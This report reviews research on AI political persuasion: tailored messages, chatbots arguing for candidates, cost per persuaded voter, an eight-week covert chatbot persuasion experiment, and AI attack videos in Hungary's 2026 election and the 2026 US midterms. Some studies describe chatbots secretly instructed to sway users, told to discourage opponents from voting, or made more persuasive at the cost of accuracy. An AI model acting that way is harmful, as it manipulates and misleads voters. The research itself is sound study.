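Before language models, microtargeting meant choosing among messages that a campaign had already made. In 2023 Ben Tappin and four colleagues measured how much this kind of targeting adds to persuasion. They tested a set of policy ads, used software to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person, and compared the result with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the ad that did best overall. In their first study, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, but most of that advantage came from ads about an immigration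 bill. For the other policy, a universal basic income, even randomly chosen ads changed opinions. Matching ads to several personal traits was no more persuasive than matching them to one.

A language model can write a different message for every reader. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for thousands of people, in some cases using their personal details. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that ads matched to a reader's personality were more persuasive than other ads, and that software could produce them automatically.

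Newer work mostly supports the more skeptical result. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report two studies on controversial American issues. They found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. Later chatbot experiments conflict with the finding on interaction, but the finding on tailoring has held up fairly well.

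These four studies tested whether a tailored message is more persuasive to its reader. None tested whether targeting reduces backlash by keeping attacks away from people they would offend.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 and wrote about a topic that mattered to them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, and rated their preference again. In most versions, the chatbot received the participant's initial preference and what they had written.

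The table shows the gap in preference the conversations created, measured as the average among people who talked to one candidate's chatbot minus the average among people who talked to the other's. In Canada and Poland, some people talked to a chatbot instructed to avoid facts and reasoned argument. In Poland, others talked to one that made the same general case to everyone.

| Election | Participants | Standard chatbot | Without facts | Without tailoring |
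|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | not tested |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions. If they were equally persuasive, each American chatbot moved people by about 1.4 points. Changes in vote intention are easier to compare with the effects of advertising. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, 2.1% more of the participants said they would vote for Harris, and after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, 1.4% more said they would vote for Trump. A single ad typically gains a candidate 0.7 or 0.8 points. The chatbots had a larger effect, but they also had about eight minutes of a paid participant's attention, while an ad has 30 or 60 seconds.

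Americans already knew a lot about Trump and Harris, which probably limited the effect. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot question on legalizing psychedelic drugs. Among people without an extreme view, those who talked to the "yes" chatbot ended up 23 points more favorable than those who talked to the "no" chatbot. A chatbot might therefore change opinions more in a race between little-known candidates than in a presidential race, although the experiments did not test little-known candidates.

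More than a month after the American conversations, people seemed to have kept about a third of their initial change. That estimate comes from relating each person's later change to their earlier one. A simpler comparison of the two groups gave a similar figure, 26%, but it was uncertain enough that the effect could have disappeared.

In the American experiment, the chatbots were also instructed to make the opposing candidate's supporters less likely to vote. They could argue, for example, that one vote makes no difference or that abstaining is a form of protest. This did not work. On a 100-point scale, Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 0.4 points higher afterwards, and Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated theirs 0.2 points higher. Neither change was statistically significant. Each chatbot did raise the stated likelihood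 among its own candidate's supporters, by about 2.5 points. If a tailored conversation that openly argues for abstention did not demobilize opponents, an attack ad seems unlikely to do so by making them cynical.

### Why the chatbots were persuasive

Removing facts reduced persuasion far more than removing tailoring. In Poland, the gap fell from 9.9 points to 2.2 without facts, but only to 8.4 without tailoring, a drop that was not statistically significant. The "no facts" instructions also banned reasoning and counterevidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from facts and how much from arguments.

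In the American experiment, conversations about policy were also more persuasive than conversations about the candidates' personal qualities. The estimates imply a gap of roughly 3.8 points for the policy conversations and 1.9 for the personal ones. This fits the British leaflet experiment, in which personal attacks backfired and policy attacks did not.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than personalization or model size, and both worked by getting the model to produce more information. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai,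 2025), a commentary on the two studies, reports that the most persuasive setup moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

These large effects are on policy opinions, which move more easily than votes for president. Still, they raised the question of whether a chatbot can persuade people better than a skilled human can. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies available by May 2025 and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. But several of those studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old, and in most the human persuaders were not especially skilled.

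Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with much better human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the British policy issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat unrelated to politics. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

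The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from volume. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Across the groups of humans and AI, the average number of claims closely tracked persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very poor at noticing when a partner made things up.

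Most of the effect was gone when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. So a campaign would still want to hold its conversations close to the election.

Information may be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people in Britain to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The second study compared eight strategies, and the one that relied on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated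 among people who already supported the cause, so chatbots, like Facebook ads, may be suited to rallying existing supporters.

### The missing test: praise against attack

None of the chatbot experiments randomly assigned some chatbots to praise a candidate and others to attack the opponent. Lin and colleagues told their standard chatbot to explain why one candidate was better than the other, which invites comparison, but also to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based" and to focus on the preferred candidate's strengths. Its messages were somewhere between a promotional ad and a mild contrast ad.

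One Polish version left out the instructions to be positive and respectful. Its gap was 8.1 points, not significantly different from the standard version's 9.9. This comparison did not test negative attacks, because the chatbots used much the same strategies with or without those instructions and seem to have been fairly polite by default.

In the study's supplement, two language models scored each conversation for how much the chatbot highlighted the opponent's negatives, its own candidate's positives, or a contrast between them. But the supplement gives no estimate of how persuasive each approach was. The closest evidence is a referee's summary of an earlier draft, in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. It says that politeness, facts and personalized replies were associated with more persuasion, while negativity and attempts to stir up anger were not.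 The same referee objected that these patterns are only correlations. For instance, a chatbot might turn to criticism when a participant is stubborn, which would make criticism look ineffective even if it helped.

A proper test would give chatbots the same number of facts and have some use them only to praise, some only to attack and some to do both. Researchers would ask participants about both candidates, any third candidate and turnout, then ask again some weeks later. In an American presidential race, Lin and colleagues' comparison of two groups of about 1,150 people could reliably detect a difference of roughly 1.2 points. That is nearly the whole effect of one chatbot, so finding a modest advantage for attack there would take several times as many people. The larger effects in Canada and Poland suggest that the test would be easier in those countries.

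Those elections would also show how a third candidate changes the effect of an attack. In Poland, compared with the opposing chatbot, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot raised his vote by 6.3 points in the first round but by 13.3 points in a runoff against his main rival. Some people whom the chatbot turned against the rival may have preferred another candidate in the first round, as voters in the Italian experiments did when a candidate attacked. But many may have favored another candidate from the start, and the difference between rounds was small for the rival's chatbot.

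The finding about volume is one reason attacks might do well. If persuasion depends on how many claims a chatbot can make, a newcomer facing an experienced incumbent would have more material for attacking the incumbent's record, while the incumbent would have more for praising it. This is only an inference from conversations about policy, and people may judge a long list of accusations differently from a long list of reasons to support a bill.

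### What a persuaded voter costs

A more persuasive message helps a campaign only if the campaign can afford to get people to read it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, a newer chatbot did no better than real 30- to 60-second campaign ads.

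The researchers then bought ads on Meta inviting people to chat. The first campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the language model added about $0.05 per conversation. If each conversation raises the chance that someone agrees by 5 percentage points, it takes 20 conversations to persuade one person, for $74 in total. The table compares this with their other methods. In the table, the second Meta campaign offered people $1 to take part, and Prolific is a website where people take surveys for money.

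| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Cost of running the model | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta ad | $3.63 | $0.05 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad with $1 offer | $2.59 | $0.05 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.34 | $0.05 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube video ad | $0.05 | none | 0.05 | $100 |

Exposure, at $3.63, accounts for about 98% of the cost of each chatbot conversation. The $0.05 for the model is an early 2025 figure, but later price changes would make little difference. If the model were free, the $74 would fall to $73, and if it cost ten times as much, the total would rise to $83. Cheaper AI therefore gives a campaign almost no extra reason to attack in this kind of outreach, because exposure costs the same whether the chatbot praises or attacks.

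The chatbot's apparent advantage over advertising is much less secure, because it depends on discounting the ad's survey effect but not the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues assumed a video ad has only 1% of its survey effect in real life, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising from $100 to about $7 per persuaded voter. They assumed the chatbot keeps its full effect, although they noticed that people who came from Meta behaved differently in the chats from those on Prolific. If the chatbot's real effect is less than about three-quarters of its survey effect, the unpaid Meta campaign costs more than $100 per persuaded voter. In all these figures, a "persuaded voter" is someone who changed their mind about college tuition, which may be easier than changing their vote.

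The chatbot is also harder to scale up. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that reached all of them would persuade about 5,500. Chen and colleagues estimated that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000, even with the 1% assumption. Showing the Meta ad to 130 million adults might persuade 57,000, but that assumes they would all respond like the first few thousand, and would respond to a political campaign as readily as to a university.

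### Eight weeks of covert argument

People already talk to chatbots for other reasons, so whoever controls a popular one might not have to pay for exposure. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built an AI assistant with web search, voice and other ordinary features, and paid people to use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, while the others used an unmodified one. At the end, some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

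The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21 points.

The covert version failed partly because it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the participants had never seen the topic raised. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of participants still never encountered it. They had chosen basic income because it fits into conversations about jobs and money. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, so a covert chatbot would have had far fewer chances to argue about those.

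But rarity does not fully explain the small effect, because even among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The assistant's remarks about basic income were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than people who had fewer.

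The difference in timing somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, while people may have seen the covert arguments days or weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect, although this group was not a random one. The covert arguments probably had less effect because they were brief and rare, and because their effect faded over time.

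The experiment resembles a company manipulating its product more than a campaign buying ads, and it did not involve candidates. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a prominent election, where opinions are firmer. A company could argue more forcefully than the researchers did, but users would be more likely to notice.

### The penalty for AI outreach

Even with the restrained version, users were more likely to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them than people who had the ordinary assistant throughout. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, all between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, but larger than the covert argument's effect on opinion.

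Campaigns that use AI openly can expect disapproval too. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain named a political issue they cared about and read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The campaign tried either to inform them or to change their minds, using either a human or a chatbot. The table shows how much worse people rated the outreach on seven-point scales.

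| | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK | Chatbot instead of human, US | Chatbot instead of human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less acceptable | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Worse view of the organization responsible | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Using a chatbot did not make people less willing to take part, so the penalty may be lost goodwill toward the sponsor rather than a smaller audience for the campaign. The study cannot show how many votes that goodwill is worth, because participants read a short description instead of talking to the chatbot. They were also all told that the campaign disagreed with them, and supporters may mind the chatbot less.

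This penalty is a form of backlash, but it applies to positive messages as well as attacks. Suppose that, for the same price, a positive message would win 1,000 votes and an attack 1,050, and that using AI loses the sponsor 100 votes either way. The totals fall to 900 and 950, so the attack is still ahead by 50. The penalty would change the sponsor's choice only if people resented AI-made attacks more or less than AI-made praise, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not compare the two. It could still affect tone if it deters candidates from using the tools more than it deters outside groups, which mostly attack.

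### Attention as the limit

Many of the researchers who found large effects in surveys doubt that campaigns could reproduce them, because most people would not choose to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point in both their study of debaters and their petition study. In the study of debaters, they paid people to take part, and the conversations with debaters and AI lasted a median of 14 minutes. In the petition study, the choice of strategy made only a modest difference to how many people signed, so they suggest that getting people to engage may matter more than finding the best argument.

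Data from real chatbots support them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude, and users asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. The people who raise politics are also likely to be the most interested in it, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

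On this view, voters already see more political messages than they can absorb, so making more of them achieves little. The argument is strong for chatbots that voters must seek out. It is weaker for text messages, which American campaigns already send by the billion. Once a campaign has paid to text someone, it could use AI to handle the replies, so volunteers' time would no longer limit the number of conversations. Limited attention may also matter less in small races and ballot questions, where a conversation can change opinions more and a few hundred votes may decide the result.

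If attention is the limit, attacks may have an advantage because they tend to get more engagement on social media. But people may click on an insult without wanting to discuss it for ten minutes, and no experiment has tested whether a hostile invitation brings more voters into a conversation than a friendly one. Such a test would not be expensive, since Chen and colleagues spent less than $500 on both of their Meta campaigns, including gift cards.

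## Hungary's 2026 election: AI videos in a national attack campaign

Hungary's parliamentary election of April 12, 2026 shows how a governing party used AI persuasion tools outside controlled experiments. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had held power since 2010. Its challenger was Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party had become a serious force only two years earlier. Fidesz, its allies and many anonymous accounts spread thousands of AI videos, many of them attacks on Magyar, and Fidesz lost badly. Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Synthetic Influence* that no other EU country had seen so many deepfakes from its own government's side.

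### Old attacks in a new format

Fidesz ran harsh campaigns long before it had AI. In 2018, billboards across the country showed opposition leaders with a slogan saying that together they would tear down the border fence. Telex's *Fidesz and AI* (2025) compares these with an AI video that the leader of the Fidesz parliamentary group posted in 2025, in which Magyar laughs as he cuts through the same fence with pliers. According to *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief from the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, the war in Ukraine was already Fidesz's main subject in 2022 and 2024. The party's emphasis shifted from "peace" in 2022 to the "Brussels elite" in 2024 and then to Ukraine itself.

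Fidesz and its allies began experimenting with AI images in 2023 and greatly increased their use in spring 2025. The international observers' *Interim Report* (ODIHR, 2026) describes frequent negative campaigning and personalized attacks in the 2026 campaign, but it does not compare the share of attacks with that in earlier elections.

Fidesz appears to have become more negative as the campaign went on. *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, a study by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, describes how the party gradually dropped its positive messages about its record and new benefits. The study attributes this to the messages' failure to change what voters thought of conditions at home, so cheaper attacks aren't needed to explain the shift. The evidence is clearer that AI made the attacks harsher. The campaign's most notorious video showed a little girl waiting for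 her father while soldiers executed him, which is more graphic than a billboard warning of war.

### The main videos and who spread them

Orbán, other Fidesz politicians and the party's official pages all posted AI videos. The most-watched ones came from the National Resistance Movement, a pro-Fidesz group with a founder on the party's candidate list. AFP reported that the group had spent more than €1.5 million on Facebook and YouTube since mid-June 2025 (*AI content spreads in Hungary ahead of 2026 elections*, The Sun Malaysia, 2025). The table lists some of the main videos that Demény and colleagues documented.

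| Date | Posted by | What it shows | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 10, 2025 | National Resistance Movement | A cartoon about Tisza's alleged domestic plans | 28 million |
| October 17, 2025 | National Resistance Movement | Magyar in a straitjacket, muttering in a psychiatric isolation room | 7.4 million |
| October 28, 2025 | Balázs Orbán, Fidesz campaign director | Magyar making statements about pension cuts that he never made | 0.5 million |
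| October 31, 2025 | National Resistance Movement | Magyar and Tisza's defense expert breaking into a couple's home to conscript the man | 10 million |
| December 2025 | National Resistance Movement | A "Tisza Santa Claus" bringing a family harmful gifts | 17 million |
| February 4, 2026 | Viktor Orbán, then National Resistance Movement | European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen phoning Magyar with orders | 5.5 million |
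| February 18–19, 2026 | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | The soldier's execution | 1.5 million |

These figures include repeat plays by the same person. Hungary has 8.1 million registered voters, so many viewers must have played the cartoon more than once. The Santa Claus video had 17 million plays, but Meta's public ad archive shows only that its ads reached at least 1.9 million users. If the number of viewers was close to that minimum, each played the video about nine times on average.

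Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza program" with absurd promises such as extra taxes on pets. Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that a tabloid about these invented promises went to every household despite a court ruling.

Much of the deception didn't need AI. In October, Fidesz's youth wing cut a recording of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, Tisza's defense expert, so that he seemed to call for mandatory military service. In the full sentence, he had said Hungary's situation did not require it. The National Resistance Movement then put the clip into its AI video about conscription.

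### Thousands of videos, but uneven reach

The clearest lesson of the Hungarian case is how much attack material one side can now produce. Two days before the vote, the fact-checking site Lakmusz reported in *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints* that 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages had spread government messages in at least 3,000 AI videos. When TikTok deleted accounts, new ones appeared.

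NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made a separate count in March. Its report, *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026), identified 34 anonymous TikTok accounts, 22 of them created within two days in January. The accounts had posted hundreds of AI videos, including some of talking animals insulting Magyar and others of fake news anchors interviewing fake experts about his temper. TikTok banned the accounts for being part of a covert influence operation. Some of them may also be in Lakmusz's count, and neither investigation could establish who ran them.

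Together, the videos that Lee and Roache found had about 10 million views, roughly as many as the conscription video had alone. The National Resistance Movement had promoted the conscription video with 30 versions of a paid ad. The number of videos produced is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks voters see.

Advertising on Facebook was cheap for anyone who could get a political ad past Meta's EU ban, which began in October 2025. Lakmusz found a new Facebook profile that shared AI videos, promoted pro-government influencers and used a Russian businessman's photograph. The profile spent just over 2 million forints (about €5,000) on ads that reached more than 7 million users, although that total probably counts many people several times.

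Without advertising, Fidesz did not get more attention by posting more. In the last week of the campaign, its politicians and their allies posted about two and a half times as much as Tisza's side but received around 3.5 million fewer reactions. These figures from Political Capital cover all posts, not just those made with AI.

### 662 ads in one constituency

The most concentrated effort was in Pest County No. 5, a constituency of about 76,000 registered voters where the Fidesz candidate was the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement Gap*, found four Facebook pages that ran 662 ads with AI videos there. Two of the pages showed the horrors of war. The other two pretended to support two small opposition parties, promoting their candidates and attacking the Tisza candidate. In one cartoon, Tisza only barks while the small Two-Tailed Dog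 Party bites. Both small parties denied any connection with the pages.

In the Italian mayoral experiment, the attack helped the third candidate and the attacker gained nothing. In this constituency, helping a third candidate was apparently the purpose. Whoever has the most votes wins the seat, so a Tisza supporter who switches to a party with no chance of winning helps Fidesz almost as much as one who stays home. Ads that suggest a third choice may also work on people who would never vote for the attacker. But nobody has identified the people behind the pages, so their aim can only be inferred from the ads. If they wanted to split the opposition vote so that Fidesz would win, they failed, because the Tisza candidate beat Tuzson.

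The targeting was also imprecise. The most widely seen ad reached 158,687 Facebook accounts, more than twice the number of registered voters, so at least half of those accounts probably belonged to people who could not vote there.

### Which videos carried a label

Labeling was inconsistent, and sources disagree even about the best-known videos. EDMO describes the war video and the von der Leyen phone call as unlabeled, while ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that both posts marked them as AI-generated. The notice may have been in the post's text rather than in the video. Orbán did mention AI in the text accompanying the phone call, but such a notice is easily lost when someone copies the video.

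Only some of the AI videos were labeled. A minister's video of Magyar raging at a computer had the words "AI-generated video" on the picture itself, according to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025). Lee and Roache found an AI label on videos in which a fake Johnny Depp warned of higher electricity prices under Magyar, but none on the fake news reports. The share of ads with labels cannot be determined because Meta's archive does not record whether viewers saw one.

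Most of the government side's AI videos were easy to recognize as AI. EDMO considered their potential to deceive so low that Lakmusz did not fact-check the most famous ones. The pension video was an exception because it showed Magyar in a realistic setting, saying things he had not said. But a video can frighten people even when they know it is fake, and the war video seems to have been made to do that.

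### The opposition's AI and its replies

The opposition had access to the same software but used it much less. The main exception was Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, a small opposition party that wanted to take the vote away from Hungarians living abroad. In February, Ellenszél published six highly realistic videos in which Hungarians abroad say they will vote for Orbán or Fidesz, and each ends in mocking laughter. Each video had between 141,000 and 330,000 views. A YouTube channel also made satirical AI videos about Fidesz.

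Tisza relied more on livestreams, longer videos and replies to comments. Political Capital calls Tisza's campaign hopeful and optimistic, but the party also attacked the government over corruption, poor public services and ties to Russia. Both sides therefore ran negative campaigns under the broad definition, though only Fidesz, the governing party, relied heavily on AI for its attacks.

AI was equally cheap for both parties, so its price can't explain this difference. Fidesz trailed Tisza 39% to 48% in mid-March polls, and Skaperdas and Grofman's model predicts that the trailing side will attack more. But Fidesz had also attacked heavily in 2018 and 2022, when most voters expected it to win. Its long experience with such campaigns and its network of friendly media and proxy groups probably explain the difference better.

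Magyar announced a criminal complaint over the pension video. He also tried to discredit attacks before they appeared. On March 10, for example, he warned that Fidesz would launch a smear campaign on TikTok with Russian help. Political Capital believes such warnings made later attacks less credible. That is plausible, since experiments have found that people resist manipulation better when warned about it, but no one measured the effect of Magyar's warnings.

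Repsense, a company that studies how stories spread online, analyzed about 180,000 Facebook posts and comments and found that criticism of the war video spread faster and further than the video itself, according to Baltic News' *Study*. Committed partisans are overrepresented in those posts and comments, so they are weak evidence about undecided voters. Outrage can also bring a video to people who would otherwise have missed it.

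### Why the result does not show that the videos failed

Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Fidesz and its small coalition partner won 38.6% and 52 seats. Turnout was a record 79.56%, so the attacks did not cause mass abstention.

The election result does not show whether the videos helped Fidesz, hurt it or made no difference. The campaign was national, and there was no similar group of unexposed voters to compare against.

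Voters also had many other reasons to reject the government. Democracy International's observation mission report, *Beyond Election Day*, names corruption, declining public services, inflation and the enrichment of the elite as decisive issues. Magyar was already a strong candidate before most of the videos appeared. In June 2025, 53% of Hungarians considered him competent to be prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán.

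Opinion polls give some evidence that the war message did not spread far beyond Fidesz's supporters. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. A separate survey found that 78% of government supporters believed Ukraine and Western actors were trying to draw Hungary into the war, while 62% of the whole population rejected the claim. The videos may still have had an effect, because fear of war might have fallen further without them. They may also have helped Fidesz keep existing supporters, which helps a party as much as winning new ones.

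Pest County No. 5, where hundreds of extra ads targeted voters, offers only a weak comparison. It is a single constituency with a government minister on the ballot, and the ads also reached people elsewhere. Even a large difference between its result and those of neighboring constituencies could have causes other than the ads.

### What voters thought of the videos

In late March, the polling company Medián interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone for Political Capital. In the survey, 73% said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were made or altered with AI. Of those who had seen such videos, 52% had at times been unsure whether one was real, and 37%, or about 27% of all adults, had believed one and later learned it was fake. The true share of people who were fooled is probably higher, because those who never discovered that a video was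 fake could not report having believed it.

The same problem affects comparisons between the parties' supporters. Among Tisza supporters, 88% said they had seen such videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer, or they may have mistaken more of them for real footage. They were also less confident that they could spot a fake.

In the survey, 90% called the use of such videos in politics entirely unacceptable. Krekó and colleagues consider this rejection a key reason the videos did not succeed. It suggests a risk of backlash, but people can disapprove of a tactic without changing their vote because of it. About 31% of registered voters chose Fidesz. Even if the other 10% of respondents had all voted for the party, roughly two-thirds of its voters would still have considered the practice entirely unacceptable. Showing whether the videos lost the party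 any votes would take a randomized experiment, and no one seems to have run one.

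## The 2026 US midterms: AI ads and the tone of the campaign

For the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, American campaigns had the same AI software as Fidesz and far more money to show voters what they made with it. Spending on AI ads rose from almost nothing in 2024 to well over $100 million. This increase doesn't show that campaigns became more negative, because the AI ads that researchers found made up less than 3% of political ad spending, and figures on the tone of the whole campaign do not seem to be out yet.

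### How many AI ads there were

The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 elections. In May 2026, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) listed 33 AI ads, with $19.7 million spent on them. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed 164 in September. Total spending on AI ads had reached $137 million by mid-October, when the project published *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) is the source for the details of the October count below. The last three columns are shares of ads, not of money.

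| Count published | Ads | Spending | Republican or conservative sponsors | Democratic or liberal sponsors | With an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cited a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter. Deck does not say who did the counting. It is probably Wesleyan's count extended to Election Day, because Deck puts the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits Wesleyan's 2024 figure of under $50,000.

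To find the ads, the Wesleyan researchers followed news reports about AI in campaigns, searched for ads with an AI label, and had their coders look for deepfakes and other AI visuals. They took spending estimates from AdImpact, a company that tracks political ads. In May the coders had just started and were behind on recent ads, so part of the jump from 33 to 164 may come from more thorough searching. But the number of ads did grow, since 20 of the 33 ads in the May count first ran after the beginning of April.

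The count is certainly too low, because no federal rule requires an AI label and Greenwood reports that only 30 states require one in some form. An ad can also use AI in ways nobody would spot. The uses range from a candidate's likeness to a replacement for stock footage of a handshake (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

The ads missing from the list probably differ from those on it. Michael Franz, who co-directs the project, said in May that it catches obvious deepfakes but misses less obvious uses of AI. The example of an obvious deepfake was an ad from the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. An ad like that makes the news because it is hostile and strange, unlike a promotional ad with an AI-made sunrise.

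This could make AI look much more like an attack tool than it is. Suppose campaigns made 1,000 ads with AI, of which 300 were attacks, and researchers noticed 60% of the attacks but only 10% of the others. Their list would contain 180 attacks and 70 other ads. It would be 72% attacks, although the true share was 30%. (These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real detection rates.)

### The ads against James Talarico

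James Talarico, a Democratic state representative, was the best-known target of AI ads in 2026. The table lists four ads from the Texas Senate race, starting with the one whose wording was closest to what Talarico had actually said or written.

| When | Sponsor | What the ad shows | Where the words came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | National Republican Senatorial Committee | Talarico reading old social media posts aloud | Real posts |
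| June | Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit | Talarico rolling out a welcome mat at the border | Half of a real remark |
| By early September | Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate | Talarico talking about God and biological sex | Real remarks, recombined and partly reworded |
| June | Citizens for Sanity | Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children | Invented lyrics |

Talarico wrote the posts used in the March ad but never recorded the readings, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). The synthetic Talarico also reportedly praised the posts in words the real one never said. Apart from that praise, the committee could have made much the same accusation without AI by showing the posts on screen and having a narrator read them. AI made the ad more vivid and perhaps gave some viewers the impression that Talarico was still proud of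 the posts.

Talarico once said that the southern border should have a "giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". Citizens for Sanity left out the lock and showed him unrolling a mat with the words "Everybody is welcome" while tattooed men with guns cheered. Paxton and other critics had often quoted the remark without the lock, so this distortion did not depend on AI either.

Paxton's ad is harder to classify as quotation or invention. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes a synthetic Talarico who delivers real remarks, sometimes out of context and with some of the wording changed. Rogelberg describes a Paxton ad in which Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a "fabricated monologue" on God and gender. The two outlets may well be describing the same ad. If so, journalists disagreed about whether it was edited quotation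 or invention, and an ordinary viewer cannot tell which phrases are authentic. In an older attack ad made from clips of a speech, viewers can at least see where the footage was cut.

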